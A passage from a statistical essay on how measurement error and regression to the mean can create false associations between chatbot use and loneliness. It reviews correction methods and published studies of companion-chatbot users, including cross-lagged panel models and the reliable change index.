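| Single loneliness question, earlier estimates | 0.46–0.60 | a different family of models | 3.2–4.3 |
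| PHQ-9 (Kroenke and colleagues) | 0.84 | retest within 48 hours | 1.3 |
| GAD-7 (Spitzer and colleagues) | 0.92 | alpha | 0.6 |
| GAD-7 (Spitzer and colleagues) | 0.83 | retest within a week | 1.4 |

The possible false effect for the GAD-7 differs by more than a factor of two depending on whether reliability is estimated with alpha or a retest. For single loneliness questions, uncertainty about reliability changes the possible false effect by more than the one-point effect in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

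*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) suggests about 0.8 as a typical reliability for a psychological scale and 0.4 for a single item. The second figure follows from the first if the scale has six equally good items. Published estimates for single loneliness questions are all higher than 0.4, though the lowest is close to it.

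### Why extra covariates may not help

Researchers often adjust for age, personality or living arrangements as well as baseline loneliness. Adjusting for these other variables can increase the bias from a noisy baseline, because the bias depends on how reliable the baseline measure is after that adjustment.

Suppose that shyness explains 40 of the 70 units of true variance in loneliness within each group, and that heavy and light users are equally shy on average. Among equally shy people, the true variance is only 30, but the error variance is still 30. Reliability therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and with a true slope of 1 the false effect grows from 3 points to 5.

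In *Compensation and Amplification of Attenuation Bias in Causal Effect Estimates*, Sengewald and Pohl (2019) showed mathematically that adding a covariate can reduce the bias from a noisy one or greatly increase it, even when there are only two covariates. A covariate that also explains much of the difference between the groups may still be worth including, since it can reduce the difference left for the noisy baseline to explain.

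### Errors-in-variables regression and latent-variable models

Errors-in-variables regression subtracts the error variance from the variance of the baseline scores before calculating the slope. With one noisy covariate, this is the same as dividing b by the within-group reliability. The method also works with several noisy covariates, but it requires an estimate of the error in each one.

Culpepper and Aguinis tested errors-in-variables regression in simulations covering 3,500 combinations of sample size, reliability and other conditions. With a baseline reliability of 0.6, its estimates of the treatment effect were off by 2.1% on average, compared with 15.8% for a latent-variable model that used a single baseline score. Lord's correction was similarly accurate, but its standard errors were too large. It detected real effects only 28% of the time, compared with 67% for errors-in-variables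 regression.

Results with real data are likely to be worse, because researchers rarely know the reliability as precisely as they do in a simulation. The usual form of the method also assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy. Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014) point out in *Correcting for Test Score Measurement Error in ANCOVA Models* that the error in school test scores is typically large and varies between students. Loneliness scores may have the same problem, especially on short scales where many people choose the lowest answer to every question.

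A latent-variable model treats loneliness as an unobserved quantity that influences the answers to several questions. It estimates how much error the answers contain from how closely they agree, and estimates the effect of chatbot use at the same time. Researchers therefore need the individual answers, not just total scores.

Westfall and Yarkoni show how much difference correcting for measurement error can make, using data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, so neither score should add much to the other when predicting behavior. In ordinary regressions, both scores seemed to contribute separately to predicting many of the 60 kinds of behavior studied, but in latent-variable models, which account for measurement error, they almost never did.

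Like alpha, these models include the effect of a bad day in their estimate of true loneliness if they are based on one survey. They can also mislead if the questions mean different things to different groups. For example, a heavy user might count a chatbot as someone to talk to, and so score as less lonely than a light user who feels the same. *Analyzing average and conditional effects with multigroup multilevel structural equation models* notes that latent-variable models let researchers test whether a questionnaire works the same way at different levels of the data, which conventional ANCOVA studies assume but do not routinely check. Similar tests can show whether it works the same way for different groups of users.

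Simulation results differ on how well latent-variable models perform. Culpepper and Aguinis found that, even with several questions, the models underestimated treatment effects by about 30%, while errors-in-variables regression was essentially unbiased. But they simulated questions that were all equally good measures, which suits a correction based on alpha. Westfall and Yarkoni found that latent-variable models kept false positives near the intended 5% when the covariate's reliability was 0.8, and not much above 10% when it was 0.4. Trying both methods would be sensible when the individual answers are available.

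### Regression calibration and simulation extrapolation

In regression calibration, researchers replace each person's baseline score with an estimate of their true level and then run an ordinary ANCOVA. With a reliability of 0.7, for example, a score of 55 becomes 56.5 for a heavy user and 53.5 for a light user.

The calculation must include the person's group, because moving everyone's score toward the whole sample's average would only rescale the baseline and leave the false effect at 3 points.

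In simulation extrapolation, researchers add more error to the data to see how it affects the result. They typically add random noise with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance, and repeat the analysis about 100 times at each level. They then fit a curve to the average estimates and extend it back to estimate the result with no measurement error.

In the running example, with a true slope of 1, the false effect starts at 3.0 points and grows to 3.9, 4.6, 5.2 and 5.6 as the noise increases. Extending a quadratic curve fitted to these five points back to zero error gives 0.8, when the correct value is zero. The method removes only about three quarters of the bias because the curve has the wrong shape.

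Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, found a similar weakness when they ran simulations. They studied error in an exposure, such as blood pressure, which usually makes an effect look too small. The median bias was 0.8% with regression calibration and −19.0% with simulation extrapolation. Confidence intervals from regression calibration contained the true value 95% of the time, as intended, compared with a median of 85% for simulation extrapolation.

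Both methods need an estimate of the error variance, which can come from repeated measurements, earlier studies or expert judgement. Nab and Groenwold suggest trying a range of values when no good estimate exists. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend the same approach for latent-variable models with a single score. In their personality data, two measures of agreeableness seemed to contribute separately to predicting illegal drug use, but this result held only if each measure had a reliability of at least 0.92. Their reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the data did not support separate contributions.

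### Measuring the baseline more than once

Averaging two baseline surveys reduces measurement error without assuming a reliability. If each survey has a reliability of 0.70 and their errors are independent, the average of two has a reliability of 0.82 and the average of four has 0.90. With a true slope of 1 and a baseline gap of 10 points, the false effect falls from 3 points with one survey to 1.8 with two and 1.0 with four.

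Researchers can also use repeated surveys to estimate the error variance, as half the variance of the differences between two surveys, and then correct for the error that remains after averaging. Nab and Groenwold give an example in which midwives measured pregnant women's blood pressure every 30 minutes. Four readings per woman gave an estimated reliability of about 0.6 for a single reading. Regression calibration raised the estimated association between blood pressure and a marker of kidney function from 1.18 to 2.04 units per 10 mmHg, but made the confidence interval almost twice as wide.

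For loneliness, a gap of several days or a week between the two baseline surveys is a reasonable compromise. If people answer both on the same bad day, the same mood affects both scores, and averaging does not remove its effect. If the surveys are months apart, their average may no longer describe how lonely people were when they started using the chatbot.

A second baseline also lets researchers test for bias. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* describes Van Breukelen's suggestion to treat the second baseline as if it were the follow-up. Suppose a company surveys people twice before any of them can use a chatbot, then compares those who later become heavy and light users. If an ANCOVA finds that future heavy users are 3 points lonelier on the second survey after adjusting for the first, the chatbot cannot have caused the difference. The test does not identify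 the cause, though, because measurement error and lasting differences between the groups could each produce this result.

### When people are selected by their measured score

Correcting for measurement error is a mistake if the observed score determined who received the treatment. In the running example, suppose that everyone who scores above 60 on an app's loneliness check-in uses a companion feature. Suppose also that the check-in has a reliability of 0.7, the feature has no effect, and nobody's true loneliness changes.

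People with the feature average 65.3 on loneliness at baseline and 60.7 at follow-up, while everyone else averages 47.1 and 48.0. The gap at follow-up is 12.7 points, 0.7 times the baseline gap of 18.1. Plain ANCOVA also estimates a slope of 0.7, so it correctly finds no effect. Errors-in-variables regression with the correct error variance of 30 would raise the slope to 1.5 and estimate that the feature reduced loneliness by 14.6 points.

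The correction fails because standard corrections assume that measurement errors are unrelated to who received the treatment, but the app selected people partly because of those errors. Plain ANCOVA does not need this assumption here, because the app selected people using only their observed scores.

Cappelleri, Trochim and colleagues (1991), in *Random Measurement Error Does Not Bias the Treatment Effect Estimate*, also used simulations to show that random error in the baseline does not bias the estimated effect when a cut-off on that baseline determines treatment. *When can we ignore measurement error in the running variable?* (2023) proves a related result for the effect on people exactly at the cut-off, provided the recorded score correctly identifies who was treated and expected outcomes change smoothly with the score. ANCOVA still depends on the regression having the right shape, because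 everyone above the cut-off is treated.

Schools face this problem when they direct help to students with low test scores. Meyer and Christian (2025), in *Controlling For Measurement Error in Evaluation Models*, studied an initiative for students whose previous scores were in the lowest quarter of their school. In simulations, standard errors-in-variables regression gave severely biased estimates of the initiative's effect. Meyer and Christian developed a version that also accounts for the link between the measurement error in a student's score and their assignment to the initiative, and its estimates were highly accurate. Unlike plain ANCOVA, this version estimates how outcomes depend on students' true achievement, which the researchers needed to measure school performance.

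Most people who choose a chatbot for themselves have never seen their loneliness score. They respond to how they feel, so the true level is usually the right thing to adjust for. *Propensity score analysis with latent covariates* (2019) formalizes this as the assumption that there is no confounding among people with the same true level and the same other characteristics. But an app might show people their scores, or recommend a companion to those with high scores and leave the decision to them. The right amount of correction then lies between none and the full amount.

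Sengewald, Steiner and Pohl (2019), in *When does measurement error in covariates impact causal effect estimates?*, agree that noisy covariates do not always cause bias. Before deciding whether to correct for measurement error, researchers should therefore find out what information users and the app had.

### False positives in very large samples

Collecting data from more users makes false findings caused by measurement error more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with a simulated summer in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removes the association between sales and deaths. But adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it feels, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves a false association. With 120 days of data, this association was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

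They also calculated false-positive rates for a predictor that has no effect of its own, using the conventional 5% threshold. The correlation in the table is the one between the predictor and the covariate, and also between the covariate and the outcome:

| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.8 | False positives, reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
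| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

False positives are most common in the largest samples, even though the correlations there are the weakest. A larger sample reduces random variation but leaves the bias unchanged, so even a tiny bias eventually becomes statistically significant. The false-positive rate usually peaks when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. At lower reliabilities, the data are too noisy to detect much.

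A chatbot company could have this problem even with a good questionnaire, because its samples can be very large. Suppose that heavy users start only 1 point lonelier than light users, the within-group reliability is 0.9 and the true slope is 0.8. The false effect is then 0.08 points, which is too small to matter. With 1,000 people in each group, it would be statistically significant about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no effect. With 100,000 in each group, it would be significant about 73% of the time, and with a million, almost every time.

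With data from millions of users, statistical significance is therefore almost useless as evidence of harm or benefit. A company should instead report the size of the effect and how it changes across plausible reliabilities. In this example, the estimated harm would disappear if the company assumed a reliability of 0.9.

Large samples still help when researchers correct for measurement error, because the correction adds uncertainty. Westfall and Yarkoni estimated how many people a latent-variable model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a partial correlation of 0.1) when the predictor and the covariate are closely related. The model would need about 800 people if the covariate were measured perfectly and about 1,600 if its reliability were 0.8. At a reliability of 0.4, the number appears to be well into the tens of thousands, which a large platform could recruit but few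 academic studies of chatbots could.

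## Does heavier use predict later loneliness?

In several studies, people who used chatbots more ended up slightly lonelier, or with slightly lower wellbeing, than others with the same baseline score. These associations are small enough that noisy questionnaires and lasting differences between people could produce them even if use had no effect. Loneliness may also have led people to use chatbots more.

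In most of these studies, researchers treat use as a continuous variable instead of comparing heavy users with light users. They regress the follow-up score on the baseline score and on minutes of use or a usage scale. This is still ANCOVA, but the correlation between use and the baseline score replaces the difference in baseline scores between the two groups.

### When participants choose their own minutes

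Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, but they did not assign how much participants used ChatGPT.

The March 2025 draft reported several effects of the assigned conditions. Voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, although this advantage shrank with heavier use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. The October 2025 revision found no significant effects of the conditions. Both versions found worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

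*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion report on the same experiment, shows one weakness of the early condition effects. It compared the conditions while controlling for how long people had used the chatbot. The condition may itself affect how long people use it, so controlling for time can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Nearly 70% of participants had never tried ChatGPT's voice mode before the study. Suppose many of them found it awkward, so that only people who badly wanted someone to talk to used it for 20 minutes a day, while all sorts of people typed for 20 minutes. Voice and text users with equal minutes would then be different kinds of people. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem.

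The link between minutes and loneliness remained after the revision, but random assignment does not support it. Even if the chatbot has no effect, one participant in five might go through a break-up in the second week, which adds 5 points to their loneliness at follow-up. Some of them might then turn to the chatbot, so that 40% of the heaviest third of users have had a break-up, compared with 10% of everyone else. The heavy users would then end the month 1.5 points lonelier than other people with the same baseline score. A perfect baseline questionnaire would not remove this difference, because the break-ups happened after it.

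Measurement error is less of a concern in this trial because the slope of 0.88 between initial and final loneliness limits how large a false effect such error can create.

The results for emotional dependence are harder to interpret. Participants first rated it after a week of use, so adjusting for that rating hides any harm from that first week. But people who were dependent after a week probably used the chatbot more over the next three weeks, which would make heavier use look more harmful than it was. These two biases work in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown.

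### How an association can arise without an effect

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, romantic partners or mentors, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured wellbeing by averaging answers to six statements, including "I feel lonely", with higher scores meaning better wellbeing.

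They looked at three aspects of use: how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they disclosed personal matters. They measured companionship in two ways, from people's stated purposes and from their descriptions of the relationship. For each aspect, they estimated a direct association between baseline use and follow-up wellbeing, and an indirect one that runs through use at follow-up. The table gives the results in standard deviations of wellbeing per standard deviation of use, after adjustment for baseline wellbeing. The last column is the sum of the direct and indirect associations.

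| Aspect of use | Baseline use, direct | Follow-up use | Baseline use, indirect | Baseline use, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Companionship (own descriptions) | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Companionship (stated purpose) | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

None of the direct associations was statistically significant. The indirect associations were significant (p-values between 0.025 and 0.048), except the one for stated purpose. On the scale of the running example, a total of −0.06 is a difference of 0.6 points.

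A simple calculation shows how easily associations of this size can arise. Suppose that nobody's true wellbeing ever changes, that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and that use has a correlation of −0.22 with measured wellbeing because unhappier people use chatbots more. The test-retest correlation, r, is then also 0.8, and baseline use has the same correlation of −0.22 with wellbeing at follow-up. With every variable in standard deviations, the regression coefficient for use is:

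false coefficient = correlation × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − correlation²)

This gives −0.22 × 0.2 ÷ 0.952, or about −0.05. Heavier users seem to lose wellbeing over the year, although nobody has changed. The cause is the residual bias from a noisy baseline, with a continuous measure of use instead of two groups.

The result is close to the totals found by Zhang and colleagues, but it depends on the assumed correlation:

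| Correlation between use and wellbeing | False coefficient, r = 0.9 | False coefficient, r = 0.8 | False coefficient, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| −0.22 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| −0.40 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

The size of the false coefficient also depends on why heavier users are less happy. In the Character.AI data, each standard deviation of baseline wellbeing predicted about 0.75 standard deviations at follow-up. If r, the correlation between baseline and follow-up wellbeing, is 0.75 and lasting circumstances keep heavier users' wellbeing lower at both times, the false coefficient is −0.06, even if the questionnaire measures wellbeing perfectly. If people instead chose their level of use because of how they truly felt at baseline, only measurement error produces a false coefficient. It would be about −0.02 if the wellbeing score's reliability equals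 its internal consistency of 0.88.

At a correlation of −0.22, the artifact could account for between a third and all of the total association for interaction intensity. A false coefficient of −0.05 would be statistically significant about 35% of the time in a sample of 439 people and about 92% in a sample of 2,000.

### Use and wellbeing in the same survey

The indirect associations have another problem, because they rely on use at follow-up, which people reported in the same survey as their follow-up wellbeing. Some people may have turned to the chatbots because their year went badly. If each standard deviation of unexpected decline in wellbeing raised use by about 0.15 standard deviations, this alone would produce the coefficient of −0.08 for follow-up intensity.

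The model used by Zhang and colleagues could not show whether unhappy people increased their use, because it predicted later use from earlier use and background characteristics but not from earlier wellbeing. The intensity scale also partly measures feelings. Besides minutes per day, it includes statements such as "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available." A low mood on the day of the survey might affect answers to both these statements and the wellbeing questions.

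Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing by simulating people's chatbot use between the two surveys. They took a weighted average of each person's baseline and follow-up use, added random noise, and repeated the analysis. The association stayed negative for every weighting, but it weakened as baseline use received more weight. The same pattern would be expected if falling wellbeing had increased use, and averaging the two reports adds no information about which change came first.

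The paper's explanation for the lower wellbeing, that chatbots displace time with other people, has the same problem. At follow-up, people who used the chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing, and multiplying the two associations gives an indirect association of −0.02. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey. Some participants may already have been seeing few people before they started using Character.AI, and the analysis cannot distinguish them from people who cut back on seeing others to use a chatbot.

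*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, linked asking ChatGPT questions and seeking its advice to lower wellbeing through increased loneliness. It used a parallel process latent change model, which estimates people's starting levels and changes on several measures together. Such a model can show that two measures tend to change together over the same six months, but researchers must assume which one affects the other.

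### Earlier use and people who drop out

Everyone in the Character.AI study had used the platform for over a month before their first survey, and 49.5% had used it for more than a year. Adjusting for baseline wellbeing would remove part of any effect of that earlier use. The small direct associations therefore provide little evidence about what happens when someone first starts using a companion chatbot, and are more relevant to whether established users continue to get better or worse.

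Only 37% of participants returned for the second survey, mainly because 59.5% of the original sample had stopped using Prolific, the website that recruited them. This accounts for about 95% of those lost. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity of use, and about 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of wellbeing.

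These losses make a simple comparison of averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure includes 743 people who did not return. Because happier people were more likely to leave, the average could have fallen even if nobody's life satisfaction had changed.

Dropout does less damage to the regression coefficients if it depends only on variables already in the regression, such as baseline use and measured wellbeing. It would bias them if, for example, heavy users whose lives had improved were especially likely to leave. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on it to the main regression. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their wellbeing. The number of tasks people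 had completed on Prolific could be that variable, since it strongly predicted who came back. The added term had almost no association with wellbeing, which is mildly reassuring, though people who answer many online surveys may differ from others in ways related to loneliness.

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, and the researchers scored their use as zero. Without these people, the coefficient for follow-up intensity went from −0.08 to −0.12. If low use went with higher wellbeing, including people who had quit should not have weakened the association, because they should have been doing well. But the change may reflect the scoring more than how people felt after quitting, because zero is an arbitrary score on some of the scales. On the self-disclosure scale, for example, even the most reserved user scores at least 1.

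### When loneliness comes before use

With more surveys, researchers can examine both directions. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). The surveys asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use.

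The researchers measured loneliness in two ways, with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and with a broader measure of social connection:

| Earlier measurement | Later measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More social chatbot use | Emotional isolation | more isolated |
| More social chatbot use | Social connection | no significant decrease |
| More emotional isolation | Social chatbot use | more use |
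| Less social connection | Social chatbot use | more use |

Dunn explains the difference between the measures in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She describes social connection as part of a more stable self-image, which chatbot use is unlikely to reshape. Feelings of isolation change more easily, so an effect of chatbots should appear there first.

This is plausible, but regression artifacts could produce the same pattern. Suppose neither loneliness nor chatbot use affects the other, and social chatbot use has a lasting correlation of 0.1 with both measures of loneliness. Suppose also the single question has a test-retest correlation of 0.55 over four months, and the broader measure 0.8. The formula gives a false coefficient of 0.045 for the single question and 0.020 for the broader measure. With 1,500 people, the first is about 2.1 standard errors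 from zero, just enough for statistical significance, while the second is about 1.3, which is not enough.

The artifact would also make loneliness appear to predict later chatbot use. Its size would then depend on the correlation between people's earlier and later reports of use, because use is now the outcome. If that correlation is also 0.55, the false coefficient is 0.045 whichever measure of loneliness is the predictor. All four results in the table could therefore arise even if neither loneliness nor chatbot use affects the other.

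The calculation applies to a model that compares people with one another. Dunn describes the findings as what happens "when people become lonelier", which suggests a comparison of each person with themselves over time. A model that makes this comparison properly would remove the lasting correlation that the calculation depends on.

Folk and Dunn's study has an advantage over the Character.AI panel because use in one four-month period predicted isolation in the next, so the two reports did not cover the same weeks. Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving, breaking up and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that these events did not predict increased chatbot use, which makes them less likely to explain the results. Other causes, such as a long illness or a worsening friendship, remain possible. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

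### Cross-lagged panel models

The usual way to study two things that may affect each other is a cross-lagged panel model. For loneliness and chatbot use, it consists of two regressions:

loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + residual

use now = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + residual

The cross-lagged coefficients are b and d. Researchers often interpret b as the effect of use on loneliness and d as the effect of loneliness on use. If b is larger, they may conclude that use is the main cause.

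Each analysis is an ANCOVA with a continuous exposure, so its estimate can be biased when people with the same baseline loneliness score differ in lasting ways, such as living alone.

*A Critique of the Cross-Lagged Panel Model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) made this objection and argued that the model can then be wrong about whether one variable affects another, which effect is stronger, and whether an effect is positive or negative. In *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (2023), Richard Lucas used simulated data to show that, under realistic assumptions, the model is very likely to find effects that do not exist. It can also underestimate real ones.

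Comparing b with d does not solve the problem. In the calculation for Folk and Dunn's broader measure, loneliness would appear to have a larger effect on use (0.045) than use has on loneliness (0.020), only because reports of use are less stable than the loneliness scores. A noisier loneliness scale could reverse the order.

Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2019) used simulations in *Predicting the Effect of a Predictor When Controlling for Baseline* to show that adjusting for baseline in a regression can create a false effect, especially when the predictor is strongly correlated with the baseline and the test-retest correlation is well below 1. Sorjonen and colleagues later checked published findings by also analysing change scores and running the regression backward in time, predicting the baseline from the follow-up.

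In the wellbeing example, when use has no effect, the forward and backward coefficients are both −0.05, and use is unrelated to the change score. The backward coefficient makes it look as if use had lowered wellbeing in the past. If each standard deviation of use instead lowered follow-up wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations, the forward coefficient would be −0.15, the backward coefficient would be +0.03, and change scores would show the 0.10 drop. A forward association is therefore weak evidence of an effect when the backward association is about the same.

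The check can fail even when there is an effect. If chatbots kept temporarily unhappy people from recovering, the forward and backward coefficients could again be equal, and the forward one could still be right, so repeating the regression in reverse does not settle the choice between change scores and ANCOVA.

### Comparing people with their own averages

Hamaker and colleagues proposed a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which separates each person's lasting level from temporary departures:

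score = average for that survey + person's lasting difference + temporary departure

The random intercept represents lasting differences between people, and the cross-lagged regressions apply only to each person's departures from their usual level. If one person usually scores 60 for loneliness and another usually scores 50, scores of 63 and 53 each count as three points above the person's usual level, assuming the overall average has not changed. The regressions therefore test whether people who use a chatbot more than they usually do are lonelier than they usually are at the next survey.

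In the example where nobody's true wellbeing changes, this solves the problem. The correlation between wellbeing and use comes entirely from lasting differences between people, and the remaining ups and downs in measured wellbeing are noise that use does not predict. The cross-lagged coefficient is then correctly zero on average.

Such a model needs at least three surveys. Two surveys of two variables provide 10 variances and covariances, which are too few to estimate the model's 13 quantities. A third survey raises the number to 21, just enough for the 20 quantities the model then has. Researchers can therefore fit the model to Folk and Dunn's four surveys, but not to the two surveys of Character.AI users.

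Some researchers defend the older model. *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research* (Orth, Clark and colleagues, 2021) argues that it suits questions about differences between people, such as whether those with low self-esteem are more likely to become depressed. *A Critique of the Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model* (Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2021) points out that the two models estimate different effects. Years of heavy use may matter more than a temporary rise above someone's usual level, and a model of departures from that level leaves those years out. The paper also shows that random intercepts have limited ability to control for unmeasured stable confounders.

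Lüdtke and Robitzsch are right that the newer model answers a narrower question. If heavy use of a companion chatbot keeps a person lonelier throughout the study, the model attributes the whole effect to lasting differences between people. A company could then find no within-person effect even though its product had harmed its most committed users. But this is a poor reason to trust the older model, which would mix that harm with every other lasting reason why heavy users are lonelier. Lüdtke and Robitzsch prefer to measure the relevant confounders and also adjust for scores from earlier surveys, but this works only if researchers know what those confounders are.

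Within-person comparisons also do not remove causes that change during the study. A month of unemployment could make someone use a chatbot more now and feel lonelier at the next survey, and the random intercept would not account for it because the person was employed the rest of the time. Only assigning use at random, as Zhao and colleagues did in their deactivation trial, accounts for such causes, measured or unmeasured.

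Measurement error also matters more once the model removes lasting differences between people. Suppose these differences account for half the variance in a loneliness score. If the scale has a reliability of 0.90, then of every 100 units of variance, 50 come from lasting differences, 40 from temporary changes and 10 from error. Removing the lasting differences leaves 50 units, of which 40 reflect real changes, so the reliability falls to 0.80. For a single question with a reliability of 0.75, it falls to 0.50. Half of what the model treats as temporary loneliness would then be error, so the model would adjust poorly for how lonely people were when they turned to the chatbot.

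The time between surveys also affects what a study can detect. If a week of heavy use makes people lonelier for a few days, surveys four months apart will mostly miss it. If loneliness leads people to a chatbot within hours, both changes may appear in the same survey, and the model would then show a correlation but not its direction. More frequent surveys would help establish the order of events, but the measures would need to be precise enough to distinguish a bad few days from a careless response.

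## Finding which users get worse

A chatbot can harm some of its users while leaving average loneliness unchanged. Suppose it makes 5% of users 10 points lonelier and the other 95% half a point less lonely. The average effect is then almost zero, and even a perfect randomised trial that measured only averages would find no harm.

A company that wants to find the 5% of users who get worse might check whether users who started out lonely changed more than others, or count the users whose scores rose. Regression to the mean distorts both results.

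### Why the loneliest users seem to gain the most

Because the change score subtracts the baseline, a high baseline score tends to go with a large fall. If both surveys have the same variance, the covariance between the baseline and the follow-up is r times that variance. The covariance between the baseline and the change score is therefore −(1 − r) times the variance, while the change score itself has a variance of 2(1 − r) times that of the baseline. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

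correlation of change with baseline = −√((1 − r) ÷ 2)

With r = 0.7, the correlation between baseline score and change in score is −0.39 even if the chatbot does nothing. The loneliest fifth of users average 64 at baseline and fall by 4.2 points, while the least lonely fifth average 36 and rise by the same amount. A company that plotted these changes might recommend its chatbot to lonely people and warn everyone else against it.

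Zero is therefore the wrong benchmark for this correlation. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on how patients recover, notes that if the two scores are uncorrelated, the expected value is −0.71. If the scores correlate at r = 0.9, it is −0.22, so a stable measure reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Oldham's method and Blomqvist's correction

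In 1962, Oldham proposed correlating the change score with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline. The covariance between the change and the average is half the difference between the follow-up variance and the baseline variance, so the correlation is zero whenever scores are equally spread out in both surveys, whatever the value of r. If a chatbot helped the loneliest users most, their scores would move closer to everyone else's, and the correlation would be negative.

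However, the spread of scores can change for other reasons. Among people recruited because they scored above 60, the spread grows by follow-up even if the chatbot has no effect. Oldham's correlation is then about +0.54, which makes it look as if the lonelier recruits got worse. The correlation also becomes positive if a chatbot helps some people and harms others regardless of how lonely they were at baseline.

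Blomqvist's correction, published in 1977, deals with measurement error directly. It divides b by the reliability, as in the correction for ANCOVA, and then subtracts 1 to get the slope of true change on the true baseline level:

corrected slope = b ÷ reliability − 1

In the running example, b is 0.7. If the reliability is also 0.7, the corrected slope is zero, which means that truly lonelier people did not change more than others. If the reliability is 0.9, the corrected slope is −0.22.

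*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* compared these methods in simulations. The ordinary correlation was always too negative, and Oldham's method failed to estimate the true correlation in most scenarios. Blomqvist's method was right on average, but only with an accurate figure for the error variance. A figure that was too low made the estimate too negative, and one that was too high exaggerated whatever correlation existed. A random effects model, which estimates a separate trend for each person, also recovered the true correlation, but it usually needs at least three surveys.

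These methods estimate whether lonelier people change more, which can happen without a chatbot, so even a correct estimate may not be what a company needs. For example, the slope of −0.22 on the good scale comes from natural recovery.

### Comparing the slopes in a randomised trial

A randomised trial can separate recovery from the effect of the chatbot, because regression to the mean is the same in both arms. Researchers add an interaction between treatment and baseline to the ANCOVA:

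Y1 = constant + effect × treated + b × Y0 + g × treated × (Y0 − mean) + residual

Here b is the slope in the control arm and g is how much the slope differs in the treated arm. If b is 0.7 and g is −0.1, the chatbot lowers loneliness by one extra point for every 10 points of baseline loneliness. If g is zero, lonelier people gain no more from it than anyone else, however much their scores fall.

The drawback is that this requires many people. In the running example, a trial needs about 800 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of one point. For the same chance of detecting a one-point difference between the effects on the lonelier and less lonely halves, it needs about 3,200 in each arm, because each half contains only half the participants and the comparison combines the uncertainty of two estimates. Using the baseline score instead of splitting people into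 halves reduces this to about 2,000 in each arm, provided the effect changes steadily with baseline loneliness. Detecting a half-point difference takes four times as many people with either method.

The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues had 625 people in total, probably too few to detect a one-point difference between lonelier and less lonely users.

### The reliable change index

Clinicians who want to know whether a particular patient has improved often use the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax developed for psychotherapy. It is the patient's change score divided by the standard error expected from measurement error alone:

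reliable change index = (Y1 − Y0) ÷ (standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

The formula includes the 2 because both scores contain error. With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points. A change counts as reliable if its index is beyond 1.96 in either direction, so a score has to rise or fall by about 12.4 points. Someone whose loneliness score goes from 55 to 68 has an index of 2.06 and counts as reliably lonelier.

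Clinicians often combine the index with a cut-off between healthy and clinical scores. *Validity of clinically significant change classifications yielded by Jacobson-Truax and Hageman-Arrindell methods* explains that patients who improve reliably count as "recovered" if they end in the healthy range and "improved" if they do not. The rest are "unchanged" or "deteriorated".

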